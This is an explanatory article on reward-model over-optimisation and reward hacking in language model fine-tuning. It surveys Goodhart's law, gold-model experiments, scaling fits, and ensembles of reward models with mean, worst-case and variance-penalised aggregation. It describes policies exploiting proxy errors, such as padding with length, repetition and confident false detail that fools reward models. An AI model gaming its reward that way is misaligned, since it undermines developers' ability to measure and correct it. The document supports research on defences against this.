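# Using several objectives and several judges to resist the gaming of a single metric

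## What goes wrong when one measure is optimised, and two ways of using several

Developers train a language model to raise a score, which is nearly always a proxy, or stand-in, for what they want. A developer may want helpful answers, but no team can read and grade every answer a model writes during training, so they use an automatic score that tends to rise with helpfulness. Every proxy has errors, and a system optimised to score well tends to produce outputs whose scores are too high. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that true quality stalls or falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score through an error or gap in the proxy.

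The same thing happens in university ratings, without any machine learning. A rating that counts selectivity goes up when a university turns applicants away, even if the entering class gets worse as a result. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

The general observation is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for control (*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives his exact wording). The popular version runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, splits the law into four mechanisms:

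- Regressional: the proxy differs from the goal by some noise, so the highest scores are partly luck.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds over ordinary cases breaks down far outside them.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together without the one producing the other, so raising the proxy leaves the goal where it was.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the proxy on purpose.

### The gold-model experiment

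Researchers studying over-optimisation need to compare the proxy score with the true score at every stage, but collecting so many human judgements costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives an answer a numerical score. They treated the scores from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true scores. The gold model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a policy (the model that writes the answers) against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold score throughout.

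All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the absolute numbers are out of date. Later researchers have kept the method, and the pattern has held up. The proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first, then flattens and drops.

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which says how far a policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

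R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α is roughly the initial rate of gain from optimisation, and β determines how soon the gains stop. In the best-of-n formula, the peak is at d = α/2β and has height α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the distance a developer can usefully go and the gain at that point. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later ran n = 60,000.

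Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues compared only these two policy sizes, and they warn that their laws may break down once models can manipulate a proxy deliberately.

Ordinary noise can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of gold score. This is half a point when the variances are equal, and it is never negative. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes one way the gold score can fall. If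 the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, then among the top proxy scores, a higher proxy score goes with a lower true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal mechanism, in which the policy's answers leave the range of the proxy's training data as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher past the point where length helps.

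Using a gold model in place of human labellers leaves out every way in which labels can misstate what people want, and reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble a human labeller. Results with real labellers are at least similar. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that human preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions as optimisation went on, until the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

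Skalse and colleagues asked when such a fall is possible at all. Write J₁(π) for the expected score of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its score under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

that is, if some change of policy raises one score and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable: cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values these at 1 and 2. A reward for attic and bedroom turns out not to be hackable, provided that the robot's choice of rooms involves no chance. Once all randomised policies are allowed, the safe cases vanish. Two reward functions then escape only if they rank all policies alike or if one of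 them is constant.

This definition is strict because it depends on whether a bad pair of policies exists, not on whether training would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. On the best-of-n curve above, the starting policy has a gold score of 0, so this happens when d exceeds α/β, which is twice the value of d at the peak.

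More training data can also improve a single proxy, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the gold-model method with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, √(log M) rises by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, with no policy training, so it is unknown whether the law holds for reinforcement learning.

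The other route is to retrain the proxy on the policy's newest answers over several rounds. Gao and colleagues had predicted from their formula that splitting the same distance d over k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming α and β stay constant across rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at a KL divergence of about 200. When they restarted the policy from its original checkpoint in every round, the fourth-round score stayed positive at similar KL divergences. Most of the gain came by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

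Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from the original checkpoint each round was the most robust choice, because a policy that continued from an over-optimised predecessor did not recover. Averaging the scores of all the rounds' reward models brought no significant gain over using only the latest one when the reward models were small (70 million parameters), but it did better with larger ones.

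### Scoring, selecting and training

The same few tools recur in nearly all experiments on the subject.

Reward models usually learn from pairwise preferences. A labeller sees a prompt x with two answers and picks one. Training then fits a score R so that the probability of preferring answer y₀ over answer y₁ is

1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A response that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so a reward model has no natural zero, and anyone combining two reward models must first put their scores on a common scale.

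KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from its starting point π₀. It is the average of log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over answers y that π writes to prompts x, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-n the literature has long used the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, so the selected answers are on (geometric) average about six times more likely under best-of-16 than under the original policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers quote it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Even if best-of-n always returns the good answer, the divergence is only log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as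 n increases. The bound is close for long free-form answers, where the same text hardly ever comes up twice.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its clipped objective, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to push the probability of an action beyond a narrow band around its previous value. This keeps each step small but does not bound the total distance. For that, developers subtract a penalty, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) did, and maximise the average of

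R(x, y) − λ log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

which is the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they suspected that this depends on the settings.

KL divergence alone is not enough to compare best-of-n and PPO. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same effect, partly because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score.

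PPO judges each answer against a baseline from a second learned model, often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and works out from the group alone how strongly to reinforce each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

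If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantages are the same if the first reward is 0.01 instead of 1. A judge that scores one of four nearly equal answers slightly higher, perhaps for its formatting, therefore moves the policy as much as a judge that has picked out the only correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. Dropping the division also has a drawback, because questions with only a few correct answers among many wrong ones then count for less.

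GRPO puts its KL penalty in the training loss rather than in the reward. The penalty does not keep the reward model up to date, and *DeepSeekMath* says that an old reward model may stop being good enough as training proceeds. The paper's iterative version of GRPO keeps retraining the reward model on new answers mixed with 10 per cent of older data.

### Redundancy and coverage

There are two quite different reasons to use more than one score, and discussions of "multiple judges" often run them together.

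Redundancy means taking several estimates of one quality, as with an ensemble of reward models or a panel of judges, which are language models prompted or trained to grade answers. The designer hopes that the members' errors differ and cancel. Averaging five estimates with independent errors of equal size cuts Var(Z) to a fifth. If both variances were 1 to begin with, then by the noise formula above each extra point of score brings 0.83 points of gold instead of 0.5. Averaging does not correct a shared error, a mistake that all or most members make on the same answer.

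Coverage means measuring several qualities, such as correctness and brevity, or the many criteria of a rubric. The designer assumes that every important quality has a measure.

The cleaning robot example shows how each way of using several measures can fail where the other works. Each clean room is still worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot can clean the attic, clean the bedroom and the kitchen, or clean nothing and spray air freshener in every room. The owner can either have three competent inspectors all look at the attic and average their marks, or post one inspector in each room, who judges by smell, and add up the marks.

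| What the robot does | True value | Three competent inspectors, attic only | One inspector per room, by smell | Three inspectors per room with different methods, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sprays all rooms | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The attic inspectors are redundant and hard to deceive, but they mark only the attic, so the best way to score well is to clean the attic and ignore the rest of the house. Hiring ten more of them would not change this. The inspectors who go by smell cover the whole house, but spray fools them, so the best strategy is to spray every room and clean nothing. Adding two colleagues in each room who look at the floor and wipe the surfaces fixes this, because a dirty room that has been sprayed then fails by two votes to one. If the two colleagues also go by smell, they make the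 same mistake and the room passes.

Both defences produce several numbers, but most training methods can use only one, so the designer has to choose an aggregation rule. Best-of-n needs a single ranking, PPO needs a single reward, and GRPO takes the mean and standard deviation of single rewards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The policy is then optimised for the output of whichever rule is chosen, so the rule is itself a proxy, and the result of Skalse and colleagues applies to it as to any other reward function.

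A rule for combining measures can create an exploit that none of the measures has on its own. Suppose one measure gives 1 point for a correct answer, another gives 1 point for a short answer, and neither makes errors. If the rule simply adds the points, a short wrong answer ties with a long correct one, and if it gives brevity a weight of 1.1, the short wrong answer scores higher.

So it is not enough to ask whether a panel or a set of rewards "works". There are three questions to put to every case:

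1. Does the panel judge fixed answers more accurately than a single judge?
2. Does it hold up when someone searches for answers, or trains a policy, to please it?
3. Does it measure everything that matters?

Doing well on one of these questions is weak evidence of doing well on the others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, on a fixed set of comparisons, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with human labellers almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another, which was 66.9 per cent of the time. In the same study, enough optimisation against a reward model still made its scores negatively correlated with human preferences. The attic inspectors would do well on accuracy and resistance to cheating even though two out of three rooms went unchecked.

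## Five reward models trained from the same base model

The simplest way to get several estimates of one quality is to train the same reward model several times and combine the scores. In 2023 Coste and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of this defence in language model fine-tuning. The method appealed partly because it costs less than using a larger reward model. Larger reward models also reduce over-optimisation, but each needs a larger pretrained model, and pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning a small model five times.

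### The experiment

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model method with open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models. The proxies were also built from Pythia models and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions, preference data and models. In the main runs, the proxies learned from 46,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled.

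People who label preferences disagree with one another about a quarter of the time or more. To imitate this, the researchers made a second version of the data with 25 per cent of the labels wrong.

An ensemble normally had five members, which started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training settings. Each trained on the whole dataset, because a member trained on a fifth of it would have been a worse reward model. The members differed only in random seed, which determined the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small output layer that turns the model's internal state into a score.

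The researchers then optimised against the combined score using best-of-n sampling and PPO. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which is a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the usual formula and took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps.

### Three ways to combine five scores

Write R₁ to Rₖ for the scores that the k members give to one answer, and R̄ for their average. Coste and colleagues compared three aggregation rules:

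- Mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- Worst case: min(R₁, …, Rₖ)
- Variance-penalised: R̄ − c · [(R₁ − R̄)² + … + (Rₖ − R̄)²]/k

The number c sets how much disagreement lowers an answer's score. The last two rules are "conservative", meaning they mark an answer down when the members disagree about it.

Suppose an answer is worth 2, and four members score it correctly while the fifth gives it 9. The mean is 17/5 = 3.4 and the minimum is 2. The four correct scores are 1.4 below the mean and the faulty one is 5.6 above it, so the variance is (4 × 1.96 + 31.36)/5 = 7.84. With c = 0.5, the variance-penalised score is 3.4 − 0.5 × 7.84 = −0.52. The table compares this answer with others.

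| Answer | True value | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent, and all members agree | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor, fools one member | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.52 |
| Poor, fools four members | 2 | 2, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 7.6 | 2 | 3.68 |
| Poor, fools all five | 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Good, but one member misjudges it | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

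Under the mean, one faulty member can put a poor answer ahead of the decent one. The worst-case rule keeps the decent answer ahead as long as at least one member scores the poor answer correctly. The variance-penalised rule does so when one member is faulty, but not when four are. No rule helps when all five make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to penalise. The last row shows the drawback of caution, as the mean correctly ranks the good answer above the decent one but both conservative rules rank it below.

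Penalising variance also lets the policy gain from small errors. If one member in five scores an answer t points too high, the combined score changes by 0.2t − 0.16ct², where c is the weight of the penalty. With c = 0.5, the policy can gain at most 0.125 points, at t = 1.25, and an error above 2.5 points lowers the combined score. With c = 0.1, it can gain at most 0.625 points, at t = 6.25, whereas taking the mean without a penalty puts no limit on the gain.

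Taking the minimum score works only if the five models' scores share a zero point, which training does not ensure. If one model's scores were all 3 points lower than the others', it would set the minimum for nearly every answer, and the other four would have almost no influence.

### Results

With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules achieved a higher final gold score than the average of the five reward models used individually. The gain was about 30 per cent without label noise and up to about 75 per cent with it (70 in the abstract). Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation under either conservative rule, but they did see it under the mean when the labels were noisy.

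The noisy runs are a better test than the clean ones. Without noise, the researchers found over-optimisation hard to produce within n = 12,500, so its absence in the clean runs is weak evidence that any rule prevents it.

Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in gold score, which depend on where the scale has its zero. Coste and colleagues calculated win rates by comparing the final answers to each prompt by gold score. With noisy labels, the 44-million-parameter ensembles beat single reward models on 57.8 per cent of prompts under the mean, 58.3 under the worst-case rule and 58.2 under the variance penalty, with a standard deviation of about one point. The mean therefore ended up very close to the other two, even though it over-optimised. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rates were much higher, at 72.3 per cent for the mean and 73.8 for the variance penalty.

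The choice of rule mattered more in PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then learned much less. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, a policy trained on the mean won 50.8 per cent of comparisons against policies trained on single reward models, which is no better than chance given a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Policies trained with the worst-case rule won 57.9 per cent, and those trained with the variance penalty won 59.0 per cent.

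Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but by only about 20 per cent under the variance penalty with c = 0.1. This fits the worked example. A policy trained on the mean increasingly produces answers that one or two members overrate, and the penalty lowers the reward for those answers.

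The pattern also held with 35 per cent label noise. With 25 per cent noise and the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable when PPO ran for 10,000 steps. Adding a fourth member to a three-member ensemble helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

The appendix reports that the individual reward model with the highest validation loss, meaning the worst fit to held-out comparisons, did not lead to over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did. A developer therefore could not have found the safe one by testing the five on fixed answers. This supports using an ensemble, which avoids having to choose a single model.

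In the sample answers, policies trained with ensembles still made factual errors. One prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy that PPO had trained on a single reward model named the right airport, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policies trained with the conservative rules repeated themselves far less, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other "about 70 miles east of the city". The airport is roughly 14 miles south of downtown. Coste and colleagues call the answers from the conservative rules strong, and they are more readable. These are only a few examples, but the set-up checked facts only to the extent that the gold model happened to reward accuracy.

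### How far the result carries

This experiment also uses the gold model's scores in place of human judgments. If the gold model scores confident detail too highly, the proxies learn to do the same, and the resulting outputs look like improvements in the final evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that an ensemble can track a larger reward model for longer, but not that it can do the same for what people want.

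The models were also small, and Coste and colleagues ask for replications with larger models and other datasets. The 1.4-billion-parameter policy did not find answers that all five reward models scored too highly in 3,000 steps, but a stronger policy might. The paper also leaves open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward models on new human labels.

The label noise also favoured the defence, because randomly wrong labels do not push the reward model in any consistent direction. The five members were trained on the same wrong labels, but each fitted them somewhat differently, and their scores disagreed much more from the start of PPO than they did with clean labels. An ensemble can average out or penalise such errors. But real labellers also make systematic mistakes. If they tend to prefer the longer of two answers, all five members learn to reward length,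 their scores agree, and none of the three rules corrects the error.

The same limit applies in theory. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved, under assumptions they call mild, that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the optimised policy's reward and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. Using four times as many models would therefore halve the remaining gap. But this kind of guarantee can only cover errors that cancel out in the average, not errors that the models share.

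Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed that the loss from optimising a proxy grows with the proxy's error and with 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. An ensemble with smaller errors should therefore need a smaller penalty, as happened in the PPO runs. Averaging alone probably does not explain the size of the effect, because averaging five independent errors makes the error only about 2.2 times smaller, while the penalty fell by a factor of 20. This rough comparison suggests that penalising disagreement accounted for much of the reduction. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) later gave evidence against relying on the average, even when the members are different models. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother, but training still collapsed late on.

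### Cheaper ensembles on one shared base

Five separate reward models need five times as much memory as one, and five times as much computation to score each answer the policy writes in training. Because all five start from the same pretrained model, later researchers looked for ways to store and run most of it only once. Let M be the number of parameters in the main network, L the number in the output layer (the "head"), and A the number in a small add-on called an adapter. The table gives the size of a five-member ensemble on a 7-billion-parameter base.

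| Design | Parameters when scoring | For k = 5, M = 7 billion | Can members disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) | 35 billion | Yes |
| One network, several heads | M + kL | 7.0 billion | Yes |
| One network, several adapters | M + kL + kA | about 7.1 billion | Yes |
| Members merged into one model | M + L | 7.0 billion | No |

The last column matters because the conservative rules, taking the minimum and penalizing variance, need several scores. A merged model gives only one, so a developer who merges the reward models can't use either rule.

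**Several heads.** A head on a 7-billion-parameter model has only a few thousand weights, so adding more barely increases the model's size. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of the three scores. In PPO runs, this shared model led to a gold score similar to that from three separate reward models, and both avoided the fall in gold score seen with a single reward model. The shared model needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model had three.

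Three heads reading the same internal state have little room to disagree, so it is not obvious that this should work. Ahmed and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement among such heads was only weakly related to actual error on summarisation. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their own open-ended instructions explain the different result, but they did not run the summarisation task to check.

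Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, called an adapter, where A has r rows and B has r columns. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each ensemble member gets its own adapter and its own head, so the members can differ inside the network as well as at its output.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the designs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using three members. LoRA alone did poorly because the base network had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first trained the whole network with three heads on one dataset, then trained the adapters on another. In best-of-n, the adapters did as well as three separate reward models, and both did better than heads alone. The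 researchers could not load three separate models for PPO. In that setting, the adapters scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of ten, and heads alone scored 4.20. The margins were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference is suggestive at best.

Zhang and colleagues found that the mean worked about as well as a conservative rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from it. This need not contradict the results above, because they stopped at n = 200, or 4.3 nats, and the mean's weakness appears when optimisation goes further.

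In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that plain LoRA members were too alike. With five members, disagreement rose quickly as the policy moved from 0 to 50 nats, but between 50 and 100 nats it could not separate good answers from over-optimised ones. They therefore rewarded diversity during training by stacking the members' A matrices and adding a term that favours a high rank, which is the number of independent rows. Stacking five identical matrices gives no higher rank than one alone. Because rank is hard to optimise, they used the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values instead. After this change, disagreement grew steadily with distance.

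Zhai and colleagues trained only 1.25 per cent of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to build the ensemble. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 72.0 per cent, against 71.0 for plain LoRA members and 68.5 for one fully trained reward model. But a policy optimised for the mean of the diverse members' scores over-optimised badly on a summarisation task. Subtracting a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the mean stopped the over-optimisation. Zhai and colleagues warn that this penalty can also hold the policy back from good but unusual answers, as in the last row of the table of scores.

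*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their weights into a single reward model. Averaging the weights of most neural networks would produce nonsense, but it works here because fine-tuning from a common start leaves the models close enough that a weighted average of any two is also good. Developers still have to train every model, but scoring takes no more compute than with one model.

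In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that averaging the reward models' weights suppresses rarely learned features more than averaging their scores does. If a fraction p of training runs learns a feature, averaging scores scales its contribution by p, and averaging weights scales it by p². For a quirk that one run in five learns, those factors are 0.2 and 0.04. When the researchers swapped 25 per cent of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels and was slightly more accurate on summaries from new sources.

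They present this as a filter that keeps what all runs agree on and removes noise. It also keeps errors that all runs share, because a shortcut that every run learns has p = 1, so p² = 1.

In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained with one reward model, as judged by the same large model that had labelled the training data. The WARM policy's score from a separate, larger reward model still collapsed eventually. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised the score's peak and delayed the collapse.

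Ramé and colleagues conclude that averaging scores does not protect against noisy labels, which seems at odds with the large gains that Coste and colleagues reported under the same 25 per cent noise. But the comparison was uneven. To limit computation, Ramé and colleagues used only two members in their score-averaging ensemble for the optimisation experiments, and they did not try the conservative rules. WARM beat score averaging when both used two members. It remained unknown how WARM compares with an ensemble of five separate members and a variance penalty.

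**Merged experts.** *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compares a single reward model, an ensemble of four, and a new design that trains several members inside one network, all on a 1.1-billion-parameter base. For the new design, Fu and Xue made eight copies, or experts, of the base model's feed-forward layers. One expert was active for all inputs, and a router chose among the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, they merged the eight into one by a weighted average, giving the always-active expert a weight of 0.75. Training took about two hours, compared with one for the single model and four for the ensemble. The merged model scored responses as fast as the single model, while the ensemble was 4.04 times slower.

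In PPO, the gold score still declined after its peak but finished well above that obtained with a single reward model. The best version won 22.0 per cent of comparisons against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean, lost 17.6 per cent and tied the rest. A version that used four routed experts per token instead of six won 11.8 per cent and lost 17.1 per cent. The result also depended on the weight of the always-active copy, and ordinary reward hacking returned when that weight was 0.1.

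Two limitations make these numbers less reliable. The gold model had learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so it could not expose errors that came from the data. The reward models were also weak. On one set of human comparisons about helpfulness, the single reward model agreed with the labels 44.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, and the best merged model agreed 57.6 per cent of the time.

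All these savings depend on the members sharing the same base model. WARM requires this, because averaging the weights of separately pretrained models does not work. But sharing a base model rules out a kind of variety that seems to help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles are more robust under optimisation when their members differ in pretraining than when they differ only in fine-tuning.

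## Reward models with separate pretraining, and the errors they still share

Researchers suspected that a shared base model makes ensemble members too alike before Coste and colleagues published their work. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement among reward models can be used to identify the answers they misjudge. They fine-tuned ensembles of 3 to 42 copies of a small language model on people's choices between summaries. Each copy had its own random output layer and a random half of the data. To measure the errors exactly, they took their labels from a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the right probability for every comparison.

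The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in error. A reward model learned no faster from the comparisons its ensemble disagreed about most than from comparisons picked at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and they proposed pretraining several models. Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026).

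### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using the design of T5, an older family of Google language models. Models of the same size differed only in random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of web text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them build five-member ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, as in Coste and colleagues, and others whose members were pretrained separately.

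There were three tasks:

- Summarising Reddit posts, with reward models trained on human preferences between summaries.
- Replying helpfully in a conversation, also with human preferences.
- Summarising news articles without contradicting them. These reward models learned from a public dataset about whether one text follows from another, with a label on each example and no pairs to compare.

The preferences came from people, so Eisenstein and colleagues had no gold model to supply a true score and used two substitutes. One was a larger T5 reward model, more accurate than the others but fine-tuned on the same data. The other was PaLM 2, a general Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data. They prompted it to choose between two answers, presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

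### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 models were nearly equal in accuracy on held-out comparisons similar to their training data. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 per cent on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models disagreed on the answers that optimisation selects. This is an example of underspecification, where the training data determine how a model behaves on familiar inputs but not on others, so models that pass the same test can act differently outside it. Collecting more preferences of the same kind may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size.

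Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model pick the best of n answers and other reward models score its pick. With 3-billion-parameter models and Reddit summaries, the average score before selection was 0.67. At n = 64, the chosen answers averaged 2.88 from the model that picked them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore showed 89 per cent of the gain measured by the picking model, and the others showed 76 per cent. These proportions were almost the same at n = 2. Larger models did not agree more closely, since the figures at 220 million parameters were 94 and 80 per cent.

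Given 16 candidate answers, two reward models with different pretraining picked the same one only 39 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on task and size. Two that shared their pretraining agreed 55 to 70 per cent of the time, and random choice would produce 6 per cent agreement.

As reinforcement learning trained the policy, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank its answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the models had different pretraining. Their accuracy on fixed answers had not indicated that this would happen.

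### Fixing the zero point for each prompt

Before combining the scores, the researchers had to give the reward models a common zero point, because preference training does not set one. Adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x does not change the fit, so a model's offset can even differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose two models score answer A 2 points higher than answer B, and a third scores B 1 point higher than A. If we add 10 to every score from the first model and subtract 10 from every score from the second, all three models fit the preference data exactly as well as before.

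| | A | B | A, shifted | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | −1 | 11 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 1 | −1 | −9 | −11 |
| Model 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Median | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | −0.5 | −1 | −9 | −11 |

The mean still ranks A first, and would with any constants, because each constant changes both answers' scores by the same amount. The median now matches the one model that disagreed with the majority. The minimum is model 2's score.

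Eisenstein and colleagues removed this freedom with a small penalty during training, proportional to

(R(x, y₊) + R(x, y₋))²,

where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The penalty is zero when the two scores lie at equal distances on either side of zero, as in the unshifted columns. The factual-consistency models didn't need it, because labels on single examples already fix the scale.

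### What separate pretraining gained

The next table gives best-of-n results under the mean, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the larger T5 model scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
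| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

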